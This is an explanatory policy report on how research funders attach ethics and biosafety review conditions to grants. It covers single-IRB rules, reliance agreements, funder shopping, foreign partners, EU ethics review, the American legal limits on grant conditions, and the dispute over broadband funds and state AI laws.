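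| Area-wide review agencies (1966) and A-95 clearinghouses (1969) | Applications after June 30, 1967 | Federal planning grants | Highway planning bodies and councils of governments | Advisory | About three years for all but six metropolitan areas | A-95 ended in 1982; many councils survived by doing other work |
| OEEC (1948) | No fixed date | No separate fund; members paid | The 1947 Paris conference | Recommended how to divide the aid; usually needed unanimity | Ten months from Marshall's speech | Yes, as the OECD from 1961 |
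| Health systems agencies (1974) | In stages over several years | Federal grants for most of their costs | Health planning agencies from 1966 | Advised states on hospital projects; could block some federal grants | About two years for most | Law repealed in 1986; most closed |

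## Handling many recipients, funders and countries

In the influenza example, one agency pays one university, and one board reviews the work. But when many institutions take part in a study, each may have its own board, and the boards may disagree. If many funders pay for the same kind of research, a laboratory can avoid review by moving to a funder that doesn't require it. In projects that cross borders, the foreign partner may have no suitable board, or its country's law may forbid what the condition requires.

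### One study and twenty boards

Suppose twenty American hospitals test a drug together and each sends the plan to its own institutional review board (IRB). The board in Ohio wants a longer consent form that explains a rare side effect, while the board in Texas wants a shorter one that patients will read. The organizers can use two forms, which means patients in the same trial learn different things, or they can write a compromise and send it back to all twenty boards.

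Having more boards review a trial does not necessarily make it safer, because each board can assume that another has dealt with the hard question. According to *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model*, Jerry Menikoff, then the federal official in charge of research protections, suggested in 2010 that responsibility becomes diffuse when many boards review one study, which may expose participants to undue risk.

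Repeated approvals also cost money. Barnett, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *The high costs of getting ethical and site-specific approvals for multi-centre research*, added up the staff time that two large Australian studies spent on approvals. In one of them, that time cost 38% of the total budget.

Some American funders first dealt with the problem by creating review boards for their own trials. The National Cancer Institute formed a central board in 2001 for its large cancer trials, and Wagner, Murray and colleagues later studied the board in *Costs and Benefits of the National Cancer Institute Central Institutional Review Board* (2009). When the federal neurology institute built a trial network, the network's 25 academic sites agreed to use a central board at Massachusetts General Hospital (Kaufmann and O'Rourke, *Central Institutional Review Board Review for an Academic Trial Network*,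 2015).

### The American single-board rules

NIH began requiring a single institutional review board (IRB) for American multi-site trials on January 25, 2018, according to Vardeny, Hernandez and colleagues. The other agencies that share the Common Rule followed, with a compliance date of January 20, 2020, as COGR's *Common Rule Overview* (2017) explained to research universities. Under eCFR's *§ 745.114 Cooperative Research*, American institutions in a joint study "must rely upon approval by a single IRB" for the part of the research that takes place in the United States. The funding agency names the board or accepts the lead institution's choice. Agencies can make exceptions, and HHS's *Single IRB Exception Determinations* lists one from 2019 and another for the COVID-19 emergency.

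The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees company-funded drug and device trials, still has no such requirement. Congress told the FDA in a 2016 law to align its rules with the Common Rule where practicable, as FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* notes. The agency published a proposal in the Federal Register (2022), and WCG, a company that sells ethics review, reported that the final rule was due in December 2024. But HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan for speeding up clinical trials, describes the FDA as only "considering rulemaking". BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) says formal rulemaking can take more than a year. Until a rule takes effect, every site in a trial without federal money may conduct its own review.

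NIH moved faster because it only had to change its grant terms, but the slower FDA rule would also cover companies that have never applied for an NIH grant.

### How a reliance agreement divides the work

To use one board, the other institutions need a reliance agreement, a contract by which one institution accepts another's review in place of its own. It works roughly like this:

1. Each institution signs the agreement. It usually also needs a federal assurance, the written promise to follow the rules on human subjects that dates from 1966. The University of Maryland, for example, requires both sides to have one.
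2. For each study, the institutions agree on a reviewing board, and every other site decides whether to rely on it. Michigan State University's *MSU HRPP Manual Section 1-3* leaves this decision to a senior official, who considers such things as the complexity of the study and the board's expertise.
3. The reviewing board examines the main plan for the study.
4. Each relying site tells the board about local matters, such as state law on consent. The board then adds the site to its approval.
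5. Once the study is running, the reviewing board decides on changes and considers reports of harm. The relying institutions supervise their own researchers and report problems to the board.

Institutions that hand a study's review to another board still have to make sure that their researchers are competent and keep to the terms of the approval. Many underestimated this work. Nichelle Cobb, an adviser to the national reliance program, says in Harvard Catalyst's *Streamlining Human Research Protections* that some expected to have no further responsibility for the study. The team leading the study also has to collect documents from every site, because many reviewing boards will communicate only with that team.

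The six universities in the influenza example would need a similar agreement for their shared biosafety board. The agreement should specify who inspects each laboratory, who can order an experiment to stop, and who tells the agency about an accident. Otherwise each university may assume the board is monitoring its laboratories when it has only read a plan.

### The SMART IRB master agreement

Before 2016, American institutions negotiated many separate reliance agreements for particular states, regions and diseases. An institution in several networks had to get its lawyers to check each agreement, according to *The SMART IRB platform*. NIH therefore paid for a single national agreement, SMART IRB, and launched it in July 2016.

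Participating institutions cannot negotiate the text of SMART IRB's *Master Common Reciprocal Institutional Review Board Authorization Agreement* (2016), which states on every page that any attempt by them to revise it is void. This makes the agreement less flexible but avoids much negotiation. Twenty institutions would need 190 contracts if every pair made a separate agreement, but only twenty signatures to join a master agreement.

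By about the end of 2024, more than 1,270 institutions had signed one of the first two versions. If every pair had signed a separate contract instead, they would have needed about 806,000. As with the highway planning bodies, a federal requirement, federal money and a ready-made template arrived close together, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

The number of signatories doesn't measure how often institutions use the agreement, but there is some evidence of use. Harvard Catalyst's *The Essentials of Single IRB Review* reports that SMART IRB's online system helped set up reliance arrangements for more than 300 collaborative studies related to COVID-19. A third version of the agreement, written partly to let more federal agencies join, was in use by October 2025. The University of Washington (2025) had signed it by then but planned to keep using other agreements too. HHS wants NIH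 to expand the program.

### Whether one board is faster

Cobb said she knew of no systematic figures showing whether single review starts studies sooner or costs less, although speed "was the whole goal". *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*, which came out of a workshop, concluded that many of the expected benefits had not appeared. Many investigators and review offices felt that the requirement had shifted the burden or even added to it.

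Studies of shared boards have had mixed results. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* describes a trial whose first hospital waited 11 months for the shared board's approval, while later hospitals waited about one month each. It also cites an earlier analysis in which shared boards decided on company-sponsored trials in a fifth of the time local boards took. *Outcomes of shared institutional review board* compared shared and local boards within one trial of treatment for high blood pressure in pregnancy. The results favored the shared board, but the differences were not statistically significant.

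Results are slow partly because institutions often keep reviewing studies they have handed over to a shared board. In the American COVID-19 treatment trials that *ACTIV trials* discusses, many sites added local checks, including reviews by their own boards, although review by a single board was compulsory. *Recruiting underrepresented individuals in a double pandemic* describes a study of researcher training that started two months late because single-board approval took longer than expected. One institution asked for a change after ceding review, which delayed recruitment there by seven weeks. The lead university reduced later delays by sending forms with the standard answers already filled in.

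Adding local review to a central board's review may nearly double the wait for approval. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* reports how long each hospital waited when the organizers of a European brain injury study sent the same plan to 66 boards. The median was 50 days where a local board decided for its own hospital and 138 days where a central board was involved, though a central approval can serve many hospitals at once. Where the central board's approval covered the whole country and no local review followed, the median was 98 days. Where other hospitals still had to go through extensive local review, it was 189 days. These are comparisons between countries, whose boards may differ in other ways, but a funder that requires a shared board should still forbid participating institutions to repeat its review.

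### A study with twenty sites

Some of the measured times can be combined to estimate how long approval would take in a twenty-site study. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* followed 14 sites with separate boards in a study of hospital improvement. On average, a site took 45 days to apply, and its board took 14 days to approve the application.

That study was probably easier to approve than a drug trial. A study cited in the account of the device trial found that approval took two months on average at research hospitals running company-sponsored trials. In the device trial itself, which used a single board, approval took 11 months for the first hospital and about one month for each later one.

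The table counts only the wait for approval, not the time sites need to prepare their applications. It assumes that separate boards all start on the same day, and that under a single board the other 19 sites apply as soon as the first has its approval. The last column shows a hypothetical later study under the same board, in which the first approval took only the usual two months.

| | Separate boards, hospital-improvement study | Separate boards, company-sponsored trial | One board, first study | One board, later study |
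|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reviews of the plan | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait at the first site | 14 days | 2 months | 11 months | 2 months |
| Wait at each later site | 14 days | 2 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| Time until all twenty sites have approval | 14 days | 2 months | 12 months | 3 months |

By these figures, a single board is much slower in its first study, although the device trial is only one case and its 11 months may be unusual. Even in the later study, the last sites start a month later than they would with separate boards in a company-sponsored trial, because 19 sites have to wait for the first.

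Replacing twenty boards with one saves 19 reviews but may not save any time, because the twenty boards can work at the same time. The benefit grows if the plan changes during the trial. Three changes would require 60 more reviews by separate boards but only three by a single board.

Experience seems to help. *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review* reports that in the Trial Innovation Network, an NIH program that helps run large trials, lead teams handled the process better once they had been through it. The network's boards also spent many hours explaining the process to researchers and institutions, and this time is easy to leave out of a budget. A funder should expect the first project under a shared board to be slow, and should keep the same board and lead team for later projects if it can.

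### Why one funder's condition leaks

When there are many funders, recipients can avoid review by choosing one that doesn't require it. A university that would lose $50,000 to review and delay has a reason to take an equal grant from an agency without the condition. That reason disappears if both agencies adopt the condition.

Suppose ten agencies each fund ten influenza projects a year, each at a different laboratory. Of the 100 laboratories, 20 plan an experiment that a board might forbid. All 20 would rather avoid review, and all are good enough to win a grant from any of the agencies.

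| Agencies with the condition | Grants available without review | Risky projects that avoid review | Risky projects reviewed or left without a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| 8 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The first eight agencies to adopt the condition review 80 projects a year and miss all 20 risky ones. The condition starts to catch risky projects only when the remaining agencies can no longer fund them all. Real funders would do better, because they specialize, a new application takes months, and many researchers do not know that a board would object to their plans. But the table shows why a few holdouts can do so much damage, and why an agency might choose to be one, since it could attract strong applicants who dislike paperwork.

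There is little direct evidence of laboratories changing funders to avoid review. The nearest evidence concerns companies deciding where to run trials. HHS reports that trials in Australia can begin within 70 days of a final plan, whereas ethics approval and contract negotiations can add up to 13 months in the United States. China's share of the world's early-stage trials overtook America's in 2021. But HHS was arguing for faster American procedures, and China had also put public money into the field, so these figures do not establish how much of the shift was due to review.

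Different rules can also apply within one institution. American universities can limit the federal rules to their federally funded studies, a choice administrators call "unchecking the box". JD Supra's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP* reports that a lack of official guidance has kept some universities from doing this, and that a new national committee hopes to provide guidance. At a university that has unchecked the box, a researcher might get a lighter review by using a foundation's money instead of federal funds.

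### What biology funders have agreed

Biology funders have taken some steps toward a common condition. In 2005 three large British funders, the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, the Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust, issued a joint policy on the misuse of research. They added a question about misuse to their application forms and told referees to look for the risk, but each funder still made its own decisions.

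The International Bio Funders' Compact is a more recent attempt, with members in more than one country. NTI led the writing of its guidance on risky proposals, which sets four requirements for research that could cause widespread harm. The researcher and funder must show that the work will be safe and secure and that they have reduced the remaining risk as far as possible. They must also expect substantial public health benefits in the near term, with a plausible plan for sharing them fairly around the world. The fourth requirement is that no safer research could achieve the same ends.

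The guidance gives funders a common set of questions, but each funder answers them itself, without a shared review. Its publication does not mean that every member of the Compact has formally endorsed it. The guidance also has gaps. Funders have to rely on other guidelines for research done entirely on computers, and NTI plans a separate framework for biological design with AI.

A laboratory could therefore still shop among funders that follow the guidance faithfully, because they might disagree about whether a vaccine experiment's benefits outweigh its risks. The guidance also has no procedure for telling other funders about a refusal. A shared board would solve both problems, but funders would have to give up some control over their grants.

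As a simpler step, each funder could ask applicants whether anyone had refused the same experiment, or approved it with changes, in the past three years. A funder could still approve an experiment that another had refused, but it would know to ask why. Applicants might lie, so funders would need permission to check with each other.

### Passing a condition to a partner abroad

Suppose the American university in the influenza example pays a laboratory in Vietnam $300,000 to collect samples and grow viruses. Under the model clause, the university has to include the review condition in the contract. The Vietnamese laboratory must then get approval from the American board before it alters a virus. But the agency has no contract with the laboratory, so if the laboratory ignores the board, the agency can only penalize the university.

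A grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, shows how oversight can fail when a recipient passes money to a laboratory abroad. Between 2014 and 2019, EcoHealth passed about $600,000 of NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for work on bat coronaviruses. NIH had told EcoHealth to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH also asked for the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks but did not get them. In 2023 HHS barred the institute from federal funding for ten years, but the work had already ended and the records were still in Wuhan.

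A funder can reduce this risk by contracting directly with the foreign partner, or by requiring the partner to send its records as the work proceeds. In May 2025 NIH stopped issuing new awards that passed money to foreign partners through an American grantee, until it could set up separate, linked grants. An American order on risky biology that month ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China.

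Flow-down can also impose requirements that a foreign institution cannot meet. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* surveyed sites in lower- and middle-income countries about joining an international study of sick children. The median approval time was only 35 days, but 15 of 66 sites had a board that met quarterly or less often, and 31 of 67 had to translate the documents into the local language. A 45-day limit on review, like the one in the model clause, would be unrealistic for some of these boards.

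### Accepting another country's review

A funder can instead accept the decision of a foreign board that it considers equivalent to its own. The Common Rule lets the head of an American agency accept another country's procedures if they protect research subjects at least as well. HHS has hardly used this power. It normally requires the foreign institution to file its own assurance and use a board registered with HHS. The board can be local, but it has to apply American rules.

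Under the European Union's regulation on clinical trials, in force since 2022, countries share a review but keep some control. A company files one application for all the countries in its trial. One country takes the lead in assessing the scientific plan and its risks, and the others can reject its conclusion only on limited grounds, such as a conflict with national law. Each country separately assesses consent forms, payments to participants and the suitability of its hospitals.

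The influenza project could divide the questions in a similar way. The risk that an altered virus will spread between people is much the same wherever someone creates it, so one board can assess the experiment for everyone. Someone in Hanoi should assess whether the freezers there have reliable power.

Before accepting a foreign board, the funder should check what triggers its reviews, whether it is independent and whether it can refuse a project. A biosafety committee that reviews only listed viruses is not equivalent to one that also covers new ones, even if its members are better qualified. The funder should recognize a board for a few years at a time and for particular kinds of research, because a change in the law or the board's membership could make it less suitable.

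### The European Union's ethics review of grants

The European Union (EU) reviews the ethics of research grants centrally but also requires local approval. Its main research program, Horizon Europe, has a budget of about €95 billion for 2021 to 2027 and funds projects that often involve partners in many countries.

Applicants first fill in a questionnaire on subjects such as human participants, personal data, animals, AI and work outside the EU, and explain how they will handle any that apply. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then screens the proposals with outside experts, who can clear a proposal, add requirements or refer a complex case for fuller assessment. Any requirements become part of the grant agreement, so a researcher who ignores them breaks a contract. The Commission can check on projects while they run, and the program's rules require it to reject proposals or end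 projects that are ethically unacceptable.

Central review does not replace local boards. Researchers must get any approval that national law requires before they start the relevant work. For work outside the EU, they must also confirm that at least one member state would have allowed it. This stops a French laboratory, for example, from moving an experiment to another continent to avoid a ban that applies in every member state.

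The EU also refuses to pay for an activity in a member state that prohibits it. Germany, for example, allows research on imported human embryonic stem cells only if the cell lines date from before May 2007, while Sweden permits work on newer ones. A joint project could use a newer line in Stockholm but not in Berlin. This rule lets countries keep different laws on embryo research and prevents anyone from using EU money to get around a national ban.

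All applicants to the program face the same procedure, so they can't avoid it by moving to another member state, though they can still look for national or private money. The Commission chooses the experts and awards the grants, which gives it the same conflict of interest as any funder that reviews its own projects. Two layers of review can also cause the sort of delay found in the brain-injury study, unless the central experts and local boards look at different questions.

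### Researchers who have no board

All these arrangements depend on researchers being able to find a board. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, interviewed 24 researchers who study computer security and privacy. Some of those outside the United States said they had no access to a review board, and one could not afford an external one. Some in industry also lacked access, though one industry team got its approval through a partner university.

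The team also examined all 1,154 papers from the field's four leading conferences in 2024. Of these, 116 involved human subjects, and most of those mentioned a review board. In nine papers, the researchers said they had wanted a board's approval but had no board to ask. Conference papers probably understate the problem, since researchers who could not get approval may have dropped their studies or published elsewhere. The interviews may understate it too, because all 24 participants came from the United States, Japan or Europe. Researchers the team contacted in India, Qatar and several other countries did not reply.

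Having a board did not guarantee a useful review. Interviewees said most boards lacked the expertise to advise on technical studies. In one well-known case, researchers submitted flawed code to the Linux operating system to see whether its volunteer developers would notice. The developers had not consented. When conference reviewers told the researchers to consult their university's board, the board decided the study did not involve human subjects.

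If a funder requires approval from "the applicant's review board", it shuts out researchers who have none and accepts a weak review from those whose board does not understand the work. The funder could instead keep its own board for applicants who need one. Suppose a program has 100 projects that need review, and eight of the applicants have no board. If the funder's board charged $10,000 a case, the cost per project in the influenza example, those eight reviews would cost $80,000. A funder that already uses a shared board could open it to these applicants for less, since the board would not need new members or staff for eight more cases.

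## Legal limits on attaching conditions to money

Suppose the university in the influenza example refuses to go to the biosafety board, loses its remaining $1.2 million and sues the agency. An American court would ask whether Congress had authorized the agency to impose the condition, whether the university could understand the terms when it accepted them, and whether the terms were related to the purpose of the grant. It would also object if the agency was trying to control what the university said outside the project. A state could also argue that it stood to lose so much money that it had no real choice.

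### Authority from Congress

Congress controls federal spending, so an agency can add a condition only if the law lets it. In 2017 the Justice Department required cities seeking a federal policing grant to let immigration agents into their jails and to notify the agents before releasing certain prisoners. Philadelphia, which expected about $1.6 million, sued. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that Congress had not given the attorney general the power to add these conditions. Several other appeals courts agreed, but the one in New York did not.

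According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026), any recipient, whether a state or a private body, can argue that the agency imposing a condition took over Congress's power to spend or broke the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies act.

Committee review of research on people has had a clear legal basis since Congress wrote it into law in 1974. Stewart's 1966 order relied only on the Public Health Service's general authority over its grants. If an agency relied on the same kind of authority today to require review of influenza experiments, the requirement would be easier to challenge.

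*The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* (2026), a law review article, argues that courts should scrutinize conditions that officials impose through enforcement choices or changing priorities more closely than conditions in a statute or formal regulation. Officials can aim these less formal conditions at a single recipient, change them quickly or keep them secret, and can impose them without debate. The article also acknowledges that too much scrutiny would interfere with running grant programs. Judges have disagreed about how far older cases about acts of Congress apply to these less formal conditions, and the Justice Department argues that they don't. An agency would therefore be safer putting a review condition in a regulation, after public comment, than in a memorandum.

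### Clear terms

A resident of Pennhurst, a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities, sued over the dangerous conditions there. A 1975 federal law gave states money for disability services. In the law's findings, Congress declared that people with developmental disabilities had a right to "appropriate treatment" in the setting that least restricted their liberty. Pennsylvania received about $1.6 million under the law in 1976, far less than such treatment would have cost.

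In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), the Supreme Court held that congressional findings in a federal grant law did not bind a state that had accepted the money. The Court compared a grant to a contract, which a recipient cannot knowingly accept without being able to tell what it requires. Congress must therefore state conditions unambiguously, and it cannot surprise recipients with new ones after they accept. The Court noted that other parts of the law used the word "condition", and that the law did not let the government withhold money over the findings.

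States used the rule that funding conditions must be clear to challenge a 2021 pandemic relief law, which offered them about $195 billion but forbade them to use it to offset tax cuts "directly or indirectly". Because money is interchangeable, almost any tax cut might violate that condition. Sixteen states had sued by the time the Congressional Research Service described the dispute in *Spending Clause Conditions and the Coronavirus State Fiscal Recovery Fund*, and in 2023 a federal appeals court agreed with a group of them that the condition was too unclear to enforce. A grant that required review of "risky" experiments without defining them would invite a similar challenge.

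The rule on clear terms also protects private recipients. The Supreme Court addressed who is bound by such terms in *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety* (2026). A prisoner sought damages from two officials personally for violating his religious rights under a law that applies to federally funded prisons. The Court ruled against him because the state had accepted the money and its terms, but the officials had not. The decision gives funders another reason to require recipients to include the same conditions in their subcontracts.

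### Purpose and pressure

In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the federal drinking-age law by seven votes to two. South Dakota, which let people aged 19 and over buy beer containing up to 3.2% alcohol, had challenged the law and stood to lose 5% of certain highway funds. The Court found that different drinking ages in neighboring states encouraged young people to combine drinking and driving, so the condition served safe interstate travel, one of the purposes of the highway money. It also found that losing 5% would pressure the state but not compel it.

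In her dissent, quoted in the National Constitution Center's *South Dakota v. Dole*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted that Congress could require a highway it pays for to be safe, but she thought it could not use the money to change state rules only loosely connected with highways. Her view would make many conditions unlawful, whereas under the majority's test the government can usually describe a grant's purpose broadly enough to cover the condition. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* found that no court had struck down a federal law for failing that test. A biosafety condition on virus research would pass both her test and the majority's.

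The limit on using federal funding to coerce states had no practical effect until 2012. The Affordable Care Act required states to extend Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, to nearly all adults under 65 with incomes up to 133% of the poverty line. A state that refused could lose all its federal Medicaid money, including money for people already covered. In *NFIB v. Sebelius*, seven justices found this coercive, and the Court let states refuse the expansion and keep their existing funds. Pasachoff (2013) observes in *Conditional Spending After NFIB v. Sebelius* that this was the first time the Court had treated coercion as more than a theoretical possibility.

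South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1% of its budget, while the federal money at stake in the Medicaid case made up more than 10% of the average state's budget. The Court did not say where between those two shares a funding condition becomes compulsion. In the Medicaid case, it also mattered that Congress had threatened the money for an existing program to make states join what the Court considered a new one.

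### Speech outside the funded work

A 2003 law offered billions of dollars to private groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad. Groups that took the money could not use it to promote legalizing prostitution, and they also had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Several groups objected that such a policy would alienate some of the people and governments they worked with and restrict what they could say with their own money.

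In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the second requirement by six votes to two. The government can decide what its program pays for, but it can't use the money to control a recipient's speech outside the program. In 2020 the Court allowed the government to apply the requirement to the groups' legally separate foreign affiliates, because foreign organizations abroad have no First Amendment rights.

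The influenza condition should be legally safe because it concerns experiments that the agency pays for. Requiring the board to read the laboratory's privately funded papers as well would not be safe. The Trump administration made a demand closer to this in April 2025, when it told Harvard to hire an outside auditor, acceptable to the government, to check students and staff for "viewpoint diversity". Harvard refused, and the government froze about $2.2 billion in research funding. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the government had violated the First Amendment, and the government appealed.

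Even within a funded project, requiring review before publication is legally risky. In 1991 a federal judge ruled for Stanford in a dispute over whether the government could require its approval before the university published preliminary results from a $1.5 million contract for research on an artificial heart device. One trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests that the clause Sahoo and colleagues proposed, requiring review before publication, would be harder to defend than one requiring review before an experiment.

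| Rule | States | Private recipients |
|---|---|---|
| The law authorizes the condition | Protected | Protected |
| The terms are clear | Protected | Protected |
| The condition fits the program's purpose | Protected | Probably protected |
| Pressure stops short of compulsion | Protected | Doubtful |
| No control of speech outside the program | No free-speech right of their own, but their employees and residents have rights | Protected |

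The fourth rule comes from the division of power between the federal government and the states, so some lower courts doubt that private recipients can rely on it. A private university would probably lose if its only argument were that it could not afford to turn down the influenza grant.

### Private review boards

An agency can follow all these rules and still face a legal challenge for giving decisions to a private board. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set terms for the rest of the industry, objecting that it gave some businesses power over their competitors. In 1940 the Court upheld a law under which private boards proposed coal prices and a federal commission approved or changed them. In 2025 it also upheld a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. A private company estimates how much money the fund needs,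 but the Federal Communications Commission decides the amount.

An advisory board fits this pattern easily. A binding private board is harder to justify, but Congress has approved several. Students can use federal grants and loans only at colleges accredited by an agency the Department of Education recognizes, and most of these agencies are private associations. The law on health research also relies on boards inside private hospitals and universities. Without a statute, an agency has less freedom to rely on an outside body. A federal appeals court said in 2004 that an agency may make its permission depend on an outside body's decision if the two are reasonably connected, but may not hand over its own decision altogether. The court's examples of outside bodies were governments, so it is uncertain how far the ruling supports relying on a private board.

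The six universities could face a problem similar to the one in the coal case. If a board member's laboratory competes with the one under review, a researcher who is turned down could say that a rival blocked her work. The agency could exclude such members from that review and guarantee an independent appeal.

If an agency sets up a board to advise the agency itself, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 may also apply. The act requires balanced membership and mostly open meetings. Open meetings can be a problem if the board discusses how to make a virus more dangerous, but the act lets agencies close some of them.

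### Changing or ending an award midway

Most federal grants follow a set of regulations called the Uniform Guidance. If a recipient breaks the terms of its award, the agency can withhold payments, refuse to cover costs or end the award. Under the regulations, the agency can also end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", if the award's terms and the law allow it.

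In 2025 the Trump administration relied on this phrase to end many grants, arguing that an agency could set new priorities and stop paying for work that no longer fit them. Recipients replied that the phrase did not let agencies abandon awards simply because a new administration wanted different research. In August 2025 an executive order directed the White House budget office to revise the regulations so that agencies could end discretionary grants for their own convenience.

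Much of the litigation has been about which court should hear these cases. NIH ended grants worth about $783 million, many on subjects such as diversity and gender identity, and a judge in Massachusetts ruled against it. In August 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that challenges to the terminations probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot order an agency to restart a grant. A different majority of five left in place the judge's ruling against the guidance behind the terminations. Recipients may therefore have to bring two cases, one challenging the policy and one seeking the money, while their laboratories go without funding.

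These cases make a funder's threats to withhold money more believable but its promises of money less believable. A university that doubts it will be paid has less reason to cooperate with a review board. An agency that wants to add review to an existing award should ask the university to agree, perhaps in return for more money, or wait until the next award. If the clause states the penalties in advance, as the specimen clause does, an agency that cancels the award is enforcing terms the university accepted.

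The federal broadband program shows how much an agency can change a program's rules midway when recipients badly want the money. Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD) in 2021 with $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet. In June 2025, after states had spent years preparing their plans, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) rewrote the rules. In its *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025), the agency blamed the Biden administration for burdens the statute did not require. States had to cancel their preliminary awards and hold another round of bidding.

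In December 2025 GAO found that NTIA's notice had changed key requirements and that the Congressional Review Act covered it, according to Cooley's *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA’s BEAD ‘Benefit of the Bargain’ Rule* (2025). That act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. But NTIA had approved plans under the changed requirements for all 56 states and territories by late August 2026.

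### Broadband money and state AI laws

The new bidding rules lowered costs and left about $21 billion unspent. States had expected to spend leftover money, which officials call "non-deployment funds", on things other than building networks, such as digital skills training. These funds are now the subject of a dispute over state AI laws.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of these laws. Senator Ted Cruz turned the ban into a condition on $500 million of new broadband money. Opponents argued that the wording would also endanger states' existing broadband grants, but Cruz's side denied this. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision on July 1, 2025.

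President Trump tried again by executive order that December. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) required the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days. NTIA, part of the department, then had to make states with listed laws "ineligible for non-deployment funds, to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Other agencies had to consider whether they could make discretionary grants conditional on states either not passing such laws or promising not to enforce them.

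This funding condition penalizes states for regulating AI, but it creates no review body. States would not submit AI laws for an opinion. The Commerce Department would draw up the list itself, in consultation with White House advisers.

The administration argues that 50 different sets of rules make compliance difficult, especially for start-ups, and that some states try to regulate conduct beyond their borders. It also objects that some laws may force AI models to give false answers, and the order cites Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as an example. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) lists other possible targets, including California's law on transparency for frontier AI and New York's RAISE Act, and notes that the order does not itself cancel any state law.

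The administration's weakest point is probably its authority to impose the condition. The broadband statute lets states use their money for several listed purposes and for others that NTIA finds necessary to the program's goals. The administration can argue that this discretion, together with NTIA's power to approve plans, lets it refuse money to states whose laws undermine those goals. States can answer that the power to approve broadband spending does not include the power to judge AI laws, and that the Senate had just rejected a similar condition. The Senate's vote makes it hard to claim that Congress wanted the condition, though it did not make the condition illegal.

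The states' argument about clarity depends on timing. With a published list, each state would know which of its laws put money at risk, and NTIA could say that it had announced the condition before releasing the funds. States would reply that they joined the program years earlier, on different terms. They could also object that a legislature cannot tell from the word "onerous" which future laws are safe.

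The order appears designed to address the question of purpose by requiring NTIA to explain how a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband construction and the growth of AI applications that need fast connections. The effect on applications might satisfy the *Dole* majority, since people have more reason to want broadband if they can do more with it. But a law that makes AI companies publish safety plans does not affect the cost of laying cable in rural Michigan, so the condition would fail on O'Connor's view.

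The states' coercion argument looks weaker. The $21 billion is a one-time sum and less than 1% of the roughly $3 trillion that states spend in a year. But some states have much more at stake than others. New Hampshire received $18.6 million for construction and has nearly $200 million left (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). States can also argue that, as in *NFIB*, the government is using money from an existing program to win a different policy.

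Free speech arguments help the administration more than the states. States have no First Amendment claim of their own, and the order suggests that some AI laws violate developers' rights by forcing them to disclose information.

The deadline passed in March 2026 without a list for any court to consider. NTIA had postponed its guidance a few days earlier, saying it needed more time to review comments. Proskauer's *What President Trump’s AI Executive Order 14365 Means For Employers* (2026) reported in April that the Commerce Department had not published its evaluation, and that a new Justice Department task force did not appear to have sued any state over an AI law. In September NTIA put some of the leftover money toward another round of construction, but left for later guidance how else the money could be used and which states would be excluded. Six senators from both parties were still asking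 for guidance at the end of the month.

The delay has also affected states that might never appear on the list. Michigan had more than half a billion dollars waiting but could not plan budgets or hire staff, according to an official quoted in KMUW's *Federal delays are holding up $21 billion for rural internet projects* (2026). Meanwhile, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI. The states may have doubted that the administration would carry out the threat, or cared more about the laws than the money.

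*NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that in November California accepted $1.4 billion in broadband money but told the Commerce Department that the grant terms were vague and did not override state law. The dispute concerns California's rules for internet and telephone companies, not its AI laws. But by objecting in writing when it took the money, California has made it harder for the federal government to claim later that the state knowingly accepted a broader reading of the terms.

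### Foundations, compute donors and European funders

The American constitutional limits bind governments, so a private foundation can demand review of a laboratory's whole program, or of every paper it publishes. The foundation still has to follow contract, tax and discrimination law. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a venture fund's $20,000 grants for businesses owned by Black women, because it considered the grants to be contracts, and federal law forbids racial discrimination in contracts. American foundations also have to supervise how companies and other non-charities spend their grants, so they already routinely require reports from these recipients.

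A company that donates computing time can likewise set its own terms and reserve the right to cut off access. Setting terms jointly with rivals is legally riskier. If the largest cloud companies agreed to refuse computing time to anyone who rejected review by a particular board, a customer could accuse them of an illegal boycott. A public supercomputer center has less freedom than a private donor, because the rule on speech also covers government benefits other than cash.

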